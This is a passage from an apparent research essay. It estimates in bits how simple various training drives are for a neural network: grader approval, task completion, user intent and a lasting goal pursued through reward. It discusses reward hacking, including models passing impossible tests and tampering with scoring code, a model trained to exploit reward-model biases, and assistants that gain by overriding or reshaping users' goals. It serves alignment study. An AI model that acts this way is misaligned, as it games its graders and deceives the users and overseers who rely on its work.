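A short pointer may not pick out quite the right thing. Hubinger's example is a duckling that has to follow its mother. "Follow the first thing you see" is a short instruction and usually works, but it fails if a human hatched the egg. A more accurate instruction would take longer to specify. In training, the network loses some reward each time the pointer is slightly wrong.

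Correction cost puts this loss in bits. Suppose the network has to earn the highest reward in every training episode, and its drive recommends the wrong action in some of them. The network could keep the drive and memorise the exceptions. If there are N episodes and k exceptions, the number of possible lists is the number of ways to choose k items from N, and specifying one list takes the base-2 logarithm of that number. With p = k/N, this is approximately

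N · H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If 1% of 10,000 episodes are exceptions, H(p) is about 0.0808, so marking the 100 exceptions takes about 808 bits. If 0.1% are exceptions, marking all 10 takes about 114 bits. Rarer exceptions take fewer bits in total but more bits each, about 11 compared with 8, because each is harder to locate.

These figures include only the bits needed to identify which episodes are exceptions. If there were 16 equally plausible replacements for the wrong action, each exception would need another 4 bits to specify which one to use. In the parking task, where one test expects the wrong charge, the network can read the expected value from the test. A single instruction to satisfy the test would therefore supply the replacement in every case and add few bits.

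### A worked example

This example uses a coding agent trained on 10,000 graded episodes, 100 of which contain a faulty test that the agent can see. All the numbers are invented to show how the accounting works. The pointers range from 8 to 20 bits. Grader approval has the longest pointer because, as Hubinger notes, a network could understand "reward" in several ways, including the output of a mathematical function or a value in a computer's memory, and the pointer must specify which one. The lasting form of outcome pursuit has the shortest because any convenient outcome will do. Machinery takes the same number of bits for every drive, so the table leaves it out.

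| Drive | Pointer (bits) | Departures from the rewarded choice | Correction cost (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approval | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Task completion | 10 | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| User intent | 14 | 100 | 808 | 822 |
| Outcome pursuit, lasting form | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

User intent departs from the rewarded choice in all 100 faulty episodes, and the assigned form of outcome pursuit would need about the same number of bits for corrections. Task completion departs less often because most instructions in this example require all tests to pass.

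The pointer for user intent is 6 bits shorter than the one for grader approval, but the list of corrections makes the total for user intent 802 bits larger. No reasonable change to the pointers would reverse that, because user intent would still need 808 bits with no pointer. The size of the list depends on the quality of the tests. Repairing 90 of the 100 faulty tests would reduce the list to 114 bits, and repairing all of them would make the total for user intent 6 bits smaller than the total for grader approval.

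The table's total for grader approval also holds only if the network always predicts its grader correctly. If it were wrong in 10 episodes, the total would rise to 134 bits, above that of task completion. The lasting form of outcome pursuit depends on the same predictions and on reliable reasoning about why reward helps. If that reasoning required more than 12 extra bits, the lasting form's total would exceed that of grader approval.

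In this accounting, a network with a lasting goal would not become simpler by dropping that goal and pursuing reward directly. The network works out the step from the goal to reward each time it acts, so removing the step saves no bits, and the change replaces an 8-bit pointer with a 20-bit one. It does save computation, but that affects speed rather than simplicity.

### A rule instead of a list

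Faulty tests have something in common that the agent can see, so the list of separate exceptions could be replaced by one rule, "where a visible test conflicts with the instructions, satisfy the test". Suppose this rule needs 3 bits for "where", 7 for "visible test", 6 for "conflicts with", 6 for "the instructions", 4 for "satisfy" and 4 for the second mention of the test, which takes fewer bits than the first because the context makes it likely. The total is 30 bits. User intent with this exception would need 44 bits instead of 822, which reduces the gap with grader approval from 802 bits to 24.

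The rule also saves more bits as training gets longer. If 1% of episodes remain faulty, listing the exceptions in a million episodes would take about 81,000 bits, but the rule would still take 30. At about 8 bits per exception, the rule is shorter than the list once there are four exceptions. The network can also learn the rule more easily, because all 100 faulty tests reinforce it, while only one episode reinforces each entry in a list.

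If the rule covered only 90 of the 100 exceptions, listing the remaining 10 would take 114 bits, for a total of 158, still far less than 822. The number of bits needed for corrections therefore depends less on how often a drive departs from the rewarded choice than on whether the departures follow a pattern that the network can encode in few bits.

However, a network with the exception is no longer driven by user intent alone. Whenever a visible test was wrong, it would write code that the user did not want, even after training. It would still differ from a network driven by grader approval in other cases, such as when a human rater preferred flattering answers to accurate ones. An estimate that allows short rules therefore compares mixtures of drives, and the count for the pure drive should include all the bits its list needs.

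Some rules for handling exceptions would make the original drive irrelevant. For example, "do what the user wanted, except where the grader would score something else higher" covers every exception, but it contains a pointer to the grader's score, and the network would follow that score whenever it conflicted with what the user wanted. The network would behave as if it had only grader approval, while also storing a pointer to user intent that never affects the result. A preference for short descriptions would favour dropping that pointer. Giving a network a good drive that fits the training data imperfectly therefore does not ensure that the drive will keep determining its behaviour, because the simplest correction may be to add the drive the trainers hoped to avoid.

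### How the figures compare with real networks

Nobody can read the length of a pointer from a trained model, but experiments with very small updates show how much a few bits can do. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7.6 billion weights, on a set of mathematical word problems. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only 13 numbers, which shifted many weights at once, as in the RoBERTa experiment. These numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and training them raised accuracy from 76% to 91%.

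The gain may be smaller than it looks, since the paper also quotes another group's figure of 88.2% for the untrained model. But the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, again with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. This fits the idea that a short message can redirect abilities built in pretraining. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best performance, as one would expect if a richer world model leaves less to specify.

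This evidence is about mathematical skill, and a drive may be harder to install than a longer style of answer. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. Still, 208 bits would hold any of the pointers in the worked example and the 30-bit rule as well, but not an 808-bit list. An update this small could not memorise 100 unrelated exceptions, so it would need some kind of rule to handle them all.

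The reward also limits how much a network can learn. Morris and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to software for training language models, puts it at roughly one bit per episode. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that small adapters (extra weights added to a frozen model) work as well as full training in reinforcement learning, as its researchers had expected from arguments about information.

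A reward that is easy to predict carries less than one bit. If the agent already passes 99% of its episodes, each result carries only about 0.08 bits, or 808 bits over 10,000 episodes. The list of exceptions takes the same number of bits because it is the record of which episodes failed. The rewards therefore contain just enough information to mark every exception, but not to specify what the agent should have done instead. The agent has to find that out by trying other actions or reading the test.

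Storage is much less of a constraint. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measured how much of their training data adapters could retain.

The smallest adapters that this 2026 study tested on Qwen2.5 models held 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter. At 2 bits each, the 808-bit list would fill about 400 parameters and the 114-bit list fewer than 60, while full training adjusts billions. An extra 808 bits is therefore a negligible share of a large model's capacity, which weakens the argument that training favours simple drives because they free parameters for other work. If training avoids such lists, this is more likely because they occupy a small share of the possible weight settings or because each exception appears too few times for the network to memorise it.

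### When training tolerates errors

The network needs all the correction bits only if it must make the rewarded choice in every episode. Reinforcement learning rarely requires this, because a network that keeps making the same mistake on a few tasks loses only a little reward.

In the parking task, correct code scores 13 points when one test is wrong. If the reward model gives 3.5 points to code with the odd exception, that code scores 13.5. Correct code therefore scores half a point less in each faulty episode, or 50 points less over 100 of them. If each remaining episode earns 14 points, the loss is less than 0.04% of the total reward.

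One can weigh this loss against simplicity by supposing that training acts as if it minimised

description length + β · lost reward,

where β is the number of bits worth adding to gain one point. Memorising an exception costs about 8 bits and gains half a point, so a list is worthwhile only if β is above about 16. The 30-bit rule gains all 50 points, so it is worthwhile if β is above 0.6. For values in between, a network that kept user intent would learn the rule but not the list.

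Switching to grader approval also gains 50 points but takes even fewer bits, adding only 6 to the pointer. The switch is worthwhile if β is above 0.12. Below that value, user intent without corrections has the lower total. With only 10 faulty tests, the gain would be 5 points and the threshold would rise to 1.2. If the pointer to grader approval were shorter than the pointer to user intent, user intent would not have the lower total at any value of β.

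When a desirable model is at a disadvantage, Hubinger describes it as some number of bits "underwater". He thinks a fairly modest change to training might make up for 10 bits, but 10,000 could require a fundamentally different process. In the worked example, user intent is 802 bits behind grader approval if the network has to memorise every exception, 24 behind if it finds the rule, and 6 ahead if the errors add no bits.

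## Task completion and user intent: modelling the task and the person

A short pointer is useful only if the network represents what it points to. Task completion requires a model of the task, and user intent also requires a model of the person who set it. Pretraining supplies much of both, but the person is harder to model because people's actions don't directly reveal their goals.

### Reading a success condition

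A network driven by task completion has to read the instruction, extract a success condition from it, recognise when the condition is met, and stop. If the instruction is to write a parking function that passes ten tests, the condition is that all ten pass, which the network can recognise from the test program's output. Any editing after that is wasted effort.

A pretrained model has seen many requests, requirements and reports of whether somebody met them, so the first three steps should be fairly easy for it. Stopping may need more training, because predicting text gives a network no task of its own to finish. Agents usually have to decide for themselves when they are done. In *Implicit Intelligence*, for example, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built simulated phone tasks in which an agent acts until it declares the task complete or has taken 50 steps.

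One way to represent success is to store a separate checker for each kind of task. Let s be the current state of the work. With n kinds of task, the network stores functions c₁(s) to cₙ(s), each of which returns 1 when its task is done, along with some way to tell which one applies. Alternatively, the network can store one general function c(x, s), which returns 1 when s satisfies whatever condition the prompt x states. The two designs cost

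K(c₁ | w₀) + … + K(cₙ | w₀) + K(selector | w₀) and K(c | w₀).

If each checker takes 40 bits and the general rule takes 60, the rule is shorter once there are two kinds of task. With 1,000 kinds, the checkers would take 40,000 bits, not counting the selector, and they wouldn't cover a new kind of task.

The conditions are as complicated as before, but they are now in the input instead of the weights. A 200-word prompt might carry a thousand bits about what counts as success, and the network doesn't have to store any of them. But it does have to interpret the conditions in every episode, which adds computation time.

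This saving depends on prompts that state the condition. If every coding episode in training rewards passing the tests, whatever the prompt says, the network can store "pass the tests" once and skip interpreting the prompt. That might partly explain why GPT-5 and o3 usually passed the impossible tests in *ImpossibleBench* even when the prompt asked only for code that followed the specification.

### Where the stated condition runs out

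The general rule takes its condition from the prompt, so it is hard to apply when the prompt doesn't contain one. For example, "Make this essay better" doesn't specify how good the essay has to be. The network has to supply that standard from its knowledge of essays and the people who ask for help with them.

Other requests have a clear condition but leave out limits. One of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's examples is "Delete old documents to free up space". Deleting the largest old files meets the condition quickly, but the user surely didn't mean to include current projects or files with no backup. A complete list of such exceptions would be very long, and most people would never think of writing one.

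A longer scenario from the same benchmark involves a user who wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. After four steps of the published run, the agent has connected the AirPods and the podcast is playing through them. But the phone is sending a different channel to each ear, and its volume balance is set well to the right, so the person with the left earbud would hear only part of the recording, and faintly. An agent that stopped here would meet two of the four items on the scenario's checklist. This agent goes on to combine the channels and centre the balance, then restarts the podcast because changing the audio setting paused it.

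The user mentioned sharing the earbuds, so a generous reading of the success condition could include both people hearing properly. Under a literal reading, the task is complete after step four. The generous reading requires knowledge of why people make such requests, so how much the network must represent for task completion depends partly on how generous its reading is.

A client might also set a condition that nobody can check in time, such as that a program has no bugs or that people will remember an advertisement in a year. The network then needs a substitute that it can check, such as finding no bugs in an hour of testing. Choosing a good substitute again requires some idea of why the client set the original condition. The more a network fills such gaps by estimating what the client would accept, the less its task completion differs from user intent.

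### Wishes, beliefs and objections

User intent requires everything that task completion requires, plus an estimate of the user's wishes, beliefs and likely objections to a particular way of doing the job. In the deletion example, the user wants to free up space without losing anything important. They probably believe that the old files are no longer needed or are stored somewhere else. If one of those files is the only copy of a current project, that belief is false, and the user would object to its deletion even though they asked for old files to be deleted.

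Beliefs matter because the same action can serve opposite goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which beats any hand Bob could have except four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he must have them. An observer who doesn't know what Alice believes can't tell which of these opposite goals she has.

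One could write the inference as

P(wish | action) ∝ P(wish) · P(action | wish, beliefs, way of reasoning),

where the action may be a request. The last factor has to include mistakes. A hurried user might name the wrong file, and the test writer who forgot the free hour asked for a charge that nobody wanted. To recover the wish, the network needs to know how people reason and how they go wrong.

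### Why simple explanations do not reveal a person's goals

In a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer could not separate a person's goals from their errors by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour, even if the observer could already predict everything the person does.

They describe behaviour as a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents the person's goals. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it represents how the person reasons, including all their biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if

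p(R) = π.

Suppose Dana pays her gas bill on time, buys an annual pass when a gym offers her one, and hardly ever goes. Most people would say that she wants to spend her money well but overestimates how often she will exercise. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give four other pairs that produce the same behaviour.

| Dana's goal | How she reasons | What buying the pass was |
|---|---|---|
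| To spend money well | Sensibly, but she overestimates her future visits | A mistake |
| None: every action is worth 0 | She pays the bill and buys the pass whatever her goal is | Neither good nor bad |
| To take exactly the actions she takes: these are worth 1 and others 0 | She picks the action worth most | Exactly what she wanted |
| To avoid exactly the actions she takes: these are worth −1 and others 0 | She picks the action worth least | The worst choice she had |
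| To waste money | As in the first row, but aiming at the opposite of her goal | An accidental success |

The paper calls the three middle rows, (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), degenerate decompositions. The planner p_π produces π whatever its goal, p_g greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π rewards whatever π would do. A minus sign before a planner means that it plans for the reverse of the goal it receives. In the last row, (−p, −R), the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

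More observations of Dana would not help, because all five pairs make the same prediction in every situation. An observer might hope that the odd ones are more complicated, but they are not. Applying p to R yields π, so any compatible pair already contains a description of the behaviour:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.

The pair in the second row needs a description of the behaviour and almost nothing else:

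K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

Together these give

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

The constants are small in any reasonable language, because they only cover operations such as applying a function or ignoring an input. The pair in which Dana has no goals is therefore within a few bits of the simplest explanation. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing both signs also adds only a few bits, so the pair in which Dana wants to waste money is about as simple as the sensible one. Counting running time as well as length doesn't favour the sensible pair, since p_π runs about as fast as the behaviour itself.

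An assistant that acts on its estimate of the person's goals can serve them badly. Its regret is the reward the person loses because it didn't follow the best policy for those goals. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some goal for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Dana's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal, so the assistant can't rule out that one.

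Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A sensible explanation has to include the size of each bias, and people's biases are full of detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the behaviour alone includes the prices people offered but doesn't have to identify which part of each price was an error.

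The conjecture is less convincing than the proof. Dana's brain may contain something like a wish to spend well and a forecast that is too optimistic. If so, the shortest program that predicts her might include both, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built on top of that program. Similarly, in physics one can "explain" any record of events with an empty starting state and a law that lists the events, but physicists don't usually give up on simple laws because of this. Even so, an advantage of a few bits over an explanation with the opposite goal would be too small to rely on.

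### What pretraining adds

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity and observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and their theorem is about an observer who lacks them.

By contrast, a pretrained language model has trained on text in which people write that they clicked the wrong button, that a friend means well but never plans ahead, or that they wish they hadn't bought the gym pass. To predict such text, the model has to predict which actions people will call mistakes, so it learns how the shared assumptions work, whether or not anything could prove them correct. In terms of description length, K(R | π) may be large while K(R | w₀) is small.

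Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to the whole training text, because writing is behaviour too. Nothing in the text proves that a person who says "I wanted tea" wanted tea and not its opposite. But a network can have a drive without such proof, as long as it has a concept that matches what people describe as their goals and a few bits to select it. A network that selected the opposite would soon lose reward.

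The reading in the third row of the table is harder to eliminate, because it is wrong only when people make mistakes. A network with this reading would treat the 6 euros entered in the test as the amount the test writer wanted to charge. In the parking task, the tariff and the test are both evidence of what someone wanted, and the network has to determine which one is mistaken.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of the modelling needed to continue ordinary text. In a story about a job application, Linda asks her former colleague David for a recommendation without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a network must keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David is hiding. Much fiction and many emails require similar modelling.

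Developers can also make user intent more prominent by writing about it. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and Marks and colleagues, who work there, see it partly as an attempt to create a new type of AI character. There is some evidence that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. In 2023, Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and others later found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the final assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of harmful ones made it behave worse. Unlike a novel about other people, a written specification could therefore connect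 the concept of user intent to the network's own role.

### Selecting an existing character

Marks and colleagues propose that this role is a character. On their account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one called the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

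If this is right, specifying a drive could take very little information. Choosing one of a billion equally likely characters takes about 30 bits, and that choice also specifies the character's aims, manners and habits. Marks and colleagues argue that training would tend to reuse characters because they already contain flexible machinery for pursuing goals, and because nearly all of an assistant's training consists of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly give the same responses. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

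Some evidence that networks reuse existing representations comes from Lu and others, who found a direction in a model's activations that they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant lies at one end of it, close to helpful, professional human types, and the same direction exists in the model before any assistant training. A good professional tries to do what the client meant, so something like the user-intent drive might come with the Assistant character. However, researchers may be overstating how much networks reuse, because, as Marks and colleagues admit, reused representations could be the easiest ones for current methods to find.

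On this account, training won't necessarily select the right professional. Pretraining text also contains flatterers, box-tickers and people who care only about their next appraisal. Which character training selects depends on what its examples suggest about the person who would produce them. In experiments by Betley and others, training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also led it to express a wish to harm people. Similar training didn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a programmer who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, while one who adds them on request is only following instructions.

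By the same reasoning, a coding agent that is rewarded for silently adding an exception for three hours of parking would become more like a programmer who cheats. If the prompt had asked it to satisfy every test, right or wrong, the same code would fit an obedient programmer. Those few extra words in the prompt may affect both how the agent behaves on that task and which drive develops.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They describe one alternative in which a simple router chooses between characters. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged might learn to predict which character would be most engaging and play it, even though none of the characters cares about engagement. If the router predicted the grader's score instead, the network would in effect have the drive for grader approval, while each character it played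 seemed to want what the user wanted. A router might take few extra bits, so the fact that a helpful character takes few bits to select doesn't show that its aims control the network's behaviour.

One experiment suggests that training changes more than the text the model writes as the Assistant. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written from the user's side, in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's text at the point where the coin had landed, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants with different tasks, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the pretrained model it was based on gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences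 may affect other text, or some mechanism outside the character may share them. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle much.

More reinforcement learning might also weaken the account. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a character. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training could produce more behaviour of this kind. They had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew considerably, but this was their impression from working with Claude every day rather than a measurement.

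### How well models act on unstated goals

If pretraining makes user intent easy to represent, models should be fairly good at working out what people leave unsaid. Recent results are mixed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios like the one with the AirPods. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 39.5%, and Gemma 3n E4B, a very small open model, managed 4.9%.

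These figures understate how often models understand people in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed, and they counted a single missed requirement as failure. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, as a person often would. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

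The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter looked at 156 partly successful attempts in which the agent could have discovered what it needed. Many agents acted without checking the calendar, the existing settings or similar sources. Others turned on the main feature but missed settings it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary. Avoiding these failures doesn't require deep insight into the user. An agent could know that people dislike losing files and still not check for a backup.

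A method called *AURA* (2026) offers some support for this reading. Before using any tools, the agent writes down what the user probably needs and estimates how far this is from the literal question. The estimate determines how much it investigates. On 100 questions in four simulated environments, the agent scored 0.07 higher on a measure of how well it covered users' implicit needs than an agent that skipped this step. The increase is modest, but it suggests that agents don't always use the understanding they have. The method also shows that, although the pointer to user intent may take few bits, finding out what a particular user needs can take many extra steps that a literal reading avoids.

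Other tests check more directly whether a model can identify a person's goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives a model a person's plan for a puzzle, such as stacking blocks, and only some of the person's goals, then asks it to name the full set. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the model has to decide which results of the plan the person cared about and which were by-products. An answer counted as correct only if it named every goal and no others, and the models had varied success. In *UserBench* (2025), simulated users start with a vague request and reveal their preferences gradually, often through hints. Leading models at the time struggled to uncover those preferences and act on them.

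These results are hard to turn into estimates in bits. A model might fail because it has a poor concept of what the user wants, because it has a good concept but doesn't apply it, or because something else determines what it does.

### Understanding intent without pursuing it

There is better evidence that a model can understand what a user wants and do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. It reports that the models showed awareness that users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked.

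These models had a concept of user intent accurate enough to classify their own behaviour, but it didn't determine that behaviour. Similarly, a good con artist has to understand what his victims want, but he isn't trying to give it to them. The argument that a user-intent drive would be simple therefore establishes only that the network has a suitable concept, which it would need whatever its drive.

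Poor performance is equally weak evidence that an assistant isn't driven by user intent. An assistant driven entirely by user intent could still leave the earbuds unbalanced because it failed to notice the problem. A task like the one with the faulty parking test gives better evidence, provided it is clear that the network represents what the user wants.

### Whose intent, and when

"What the user wanted" is also ambiguous, because in training there is often no real user, only a prompt that a developer or another model wrote. A network might instead learn to do what the developer would want, which usually but not always means helping the user. If a car park's owner asked for a function that secretly overcharged visitors, the developer would not want the network to write it.

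Each person's intent also has idealised versions. Someone who asks for comments on a poem may hope for praise, but might prefer honest criticism if they knew an editor was about to read it, and something else after thinking about why they write. With two people and three versions of what each wants, there are six candidates. Choosing one takes less than three bits, but it is difficult to train a model to pick the right one because most training episodes reward all six equally.

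The idealised versions are especially unclear because they depend on what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side. They also cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. If a network pursues what a user would want after ideal reflection, the result may depend on whose idea of good reasoning it uses and which arguments it models the user as hearing first.

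A network could also satisfy a user's wishes by changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse an assistant that can override a person's behaviour. They find that if the person is not fully rational, the assistant can do better by its own estimate by taking control. It may even gain by pushing the person towards a goal that is easier to satisfy, provided it gives that goal some small chance of being the true one. A pointer to what the user wanted when they set the task would remove the reason to change their wishes, but the network would then also disregard a genuine change of mind halfway through.

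## Grader approval and outcome pursuit: modelling the grader

A network that pursues grader approval doesn't have to work out whose wishes count, because the score determines this, but it does have to predict the score. The lasting form of outcome pursuit requires the same predictions, because the network earns reward as a means to something else, and it also requires reasoning about how training works. The assigned form requires little knowledge of graders but wider knowledge of the world.

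### What the network has to predict

To seek grader approval, a network must estimate whether anything will grade the episode, which grader it will be, and what score that grader will give.

The first estimate, the probability g that a grader is present, matters little if grader approval is the network's only drive. If one action would score Δ points more than another, its expected advantage is g · Δ, which is positive for any g above zero. The network should therefore behave as if a grader were present even when its estimate of g is very low. Redwood Research considers it plausible that reward-seekers would act this way after release, though it regards their behaviour then as an open question. In a network with mixed drives, a small g would let another drive determine the action.

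The identity of the grader matters more. In the parking task, suppose the agent suspects that the ten visible tests, one of them faulty, are not the ones that count. The score might come from ten hidden tests that are all correct. The reward model adds its points in either case, 4 for correct code and *r* for code with the odd exception. If q is the probability that the visible tests count, the expected scores are

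correct code: 13q + 14(1 − q) = 14 − q

code with the exception: (10 + r)q + (9 + r)(1 − q) = 9 + q + r.

The exception is worth adding if 2*q* + *r* is above 5. When *r* is 3.5, that requires the agent to be more than 75% sure that the visible tests count. An agent driven by user intent doesn't need this calculation, because it follows the tariff whatever *q* is.

Predicting the score requires knowledge of the particular grader. If the grader is a set of unit tests, the agent can often run them. If it is a reward model, the agent has to know what such models tend to score highly, and its estimate of *r* could easily be wrong by a point.

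### What counts as approval

The grader's approval could mean several things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the implemented reward function, a program that turns information about the situation into a number, from the observed reward, the number the agent tries to maximise. Suppose the program gives a piece of code 13 points, a fault records this as 31, and a person who read the code would have called it poor. A drive for grader approval could aim at the program's output, the recorded number or the person's verdict. The three agree as long as the equipment works and the program reflects the person's opinion.

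A pointer to a person is no clearer. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger notes that it could pick out what a particular human says, what the human in a certain chair says, or what Bob, the head of the company, says. He illustrates a slightly wrong pointer with a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If the duckling has imprinted on a human, it will keep following that human even after learning which bird is its mother, because it was never trying to follow its mother. Similarly, a network that sought Bob's approval would keep trying to please Bob after learning that someone else had taken over the grading, and would lose reward until training corrected the pointer.

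Hubinger concludes that a drive for the reward signal itself is probably unlikely, because the signal is usually complicated to specify in terms of the agent's surroundings. He expects the simplest pointer to go through things the model already has concepts for, such as people. He also argues that varied training could separate the candidates, for example by changing the bits in the computer while keeping the human's instructions fixed.

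This is more convincing for an agent that has only seen a game screen than for a pretrained language model. Hubinger himself points out that language models have to predict machine-learning papers, so they learn a lot about how training works. In 2022 he thought they did not yet know that they were being trained themselves, but he expected agents that act in the world to learn this early. The o3 transcript that Højmark and colleagues published shows a model using information about its own grader, so "the score for this attempt" is probably an ordinary concept for such a model.

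Hubinger and others have argued elsewhere that minimising the error in predicting the next word is about as simple a goal as the simplest long-term ones. Carlsmith also doesn't see why that goal should be much simpler than reward on the episode. Both refer to a number that the training process computes from the network's output.

The ambiguity may make grader approval easier to specify, because any reading of "approval" that works in training is enough, and several do. If sixteen readings were equally prominent and four of them never disagreed in training, specifying one of those four, no matter which, would take 2 bits, while specifying a particular one would take 4. The lasting form of outcome pursuit has the same kind of freedom, with far more options that would work.

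The readings can also differ in how much of the future they cover. In many reinforcement learning methods, training strengthens an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how quickly the weight given to later rewards shrinks. Redwood Research distinguishes a network that seeks reward over the whole episode from one in which each action seeks only its own return. It expects the two to behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models. They behave differently when rewards arrive at several steps, or when technical details such as limits on the size of each update affect some actions more than others.

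### One rule for many graders

As with success conditions, when the number of graders grows, one general rule, "get a high score from whatever is scoring here", soon takes fewer bits than a separate rule for each grader. The general rule also covers new graders, provided the network can infer from the prompt what they are likely to check.

The other general drives offer the same saving, since "do what the user wanted" also covers every kind of grader in one rule. The saving therefore favours any general drive over a patchwork, but it doesn't favour grader approval over the others. Grader approval does have an advantage in fit, because its rule matches the reward by definition, while how closely the other rules match it depends on how well the developers built their graders.

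The rule does not include the grader's peculiarities. A reward model might give higher marks to answers that mention a famous scientist, and no general knowledge of grading would predict that. The cost of grader approval should therefore have another term:

C(approval) = pointer + machinery + K(grader model | w₀) + corrections.

Suppose a reward model has 30 such quirks and each takes 15 bits to describe. Learning them from reward adds 450 bits to the grader model. To earn the same extra reward, a network driven by user intent would have to store each quirk as an exception. That would take about as many bits, so the quirks make little difference to the comparison.

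Facts about the grader make a large difference if the network already knows them from pretraining. It then needs no further capacity to represent them, and a network driven by grader approval can act on all of them at once. A network driven by user intent has the same facts but no reason to act on them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and the finished model exploited the other five too. Forty-seven separate habits would not have extended to the other five biases, so the model had probably connected the information about reward models to its actions in some general way.

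The experiment shows that a language model can form a representation of the grader by reading, then use it by following a general rule. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces, because the researchers chose the documents and training examples to create this objective. The model might instead have learned that assistants like itself do whatever these documents describe, which would produce the same answers without predicting a score.

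### Predicting the evaluator or reporting the truth

In many tasks, a network could earn reward either by getting things right or by predicting what the grader will believe is right. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask which would be simpler to represent.

In their example, a vault protects a diamond, and an AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. The developers add a second component, the reporter, which uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to answer correctly, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones in which a thief might have fooled the camera.

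Two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, would do equally well in training. The translator finds the part of the system's calculations that represents the diamond and converts it into human terms. The simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree when the diamond is gone but the video still shows it. If people made mistakes in the training answers, only the simulator would reproduce those mistakes. The simulator resembles a drive for grader approval, while the translator gives the honest answer that a user would normally want.

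It seems at first that a preference for simplicity should favour the translator. To analyse this, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the system and the person each reason with a network of variables connected by probabilities. The two lengths are then roughly

K(translator) ≈ sum over human concepts of K(concept | system's variables)

K(simulator) ≈ K(the person's whole model) + K(how to reason with it) + K(how to read the video).

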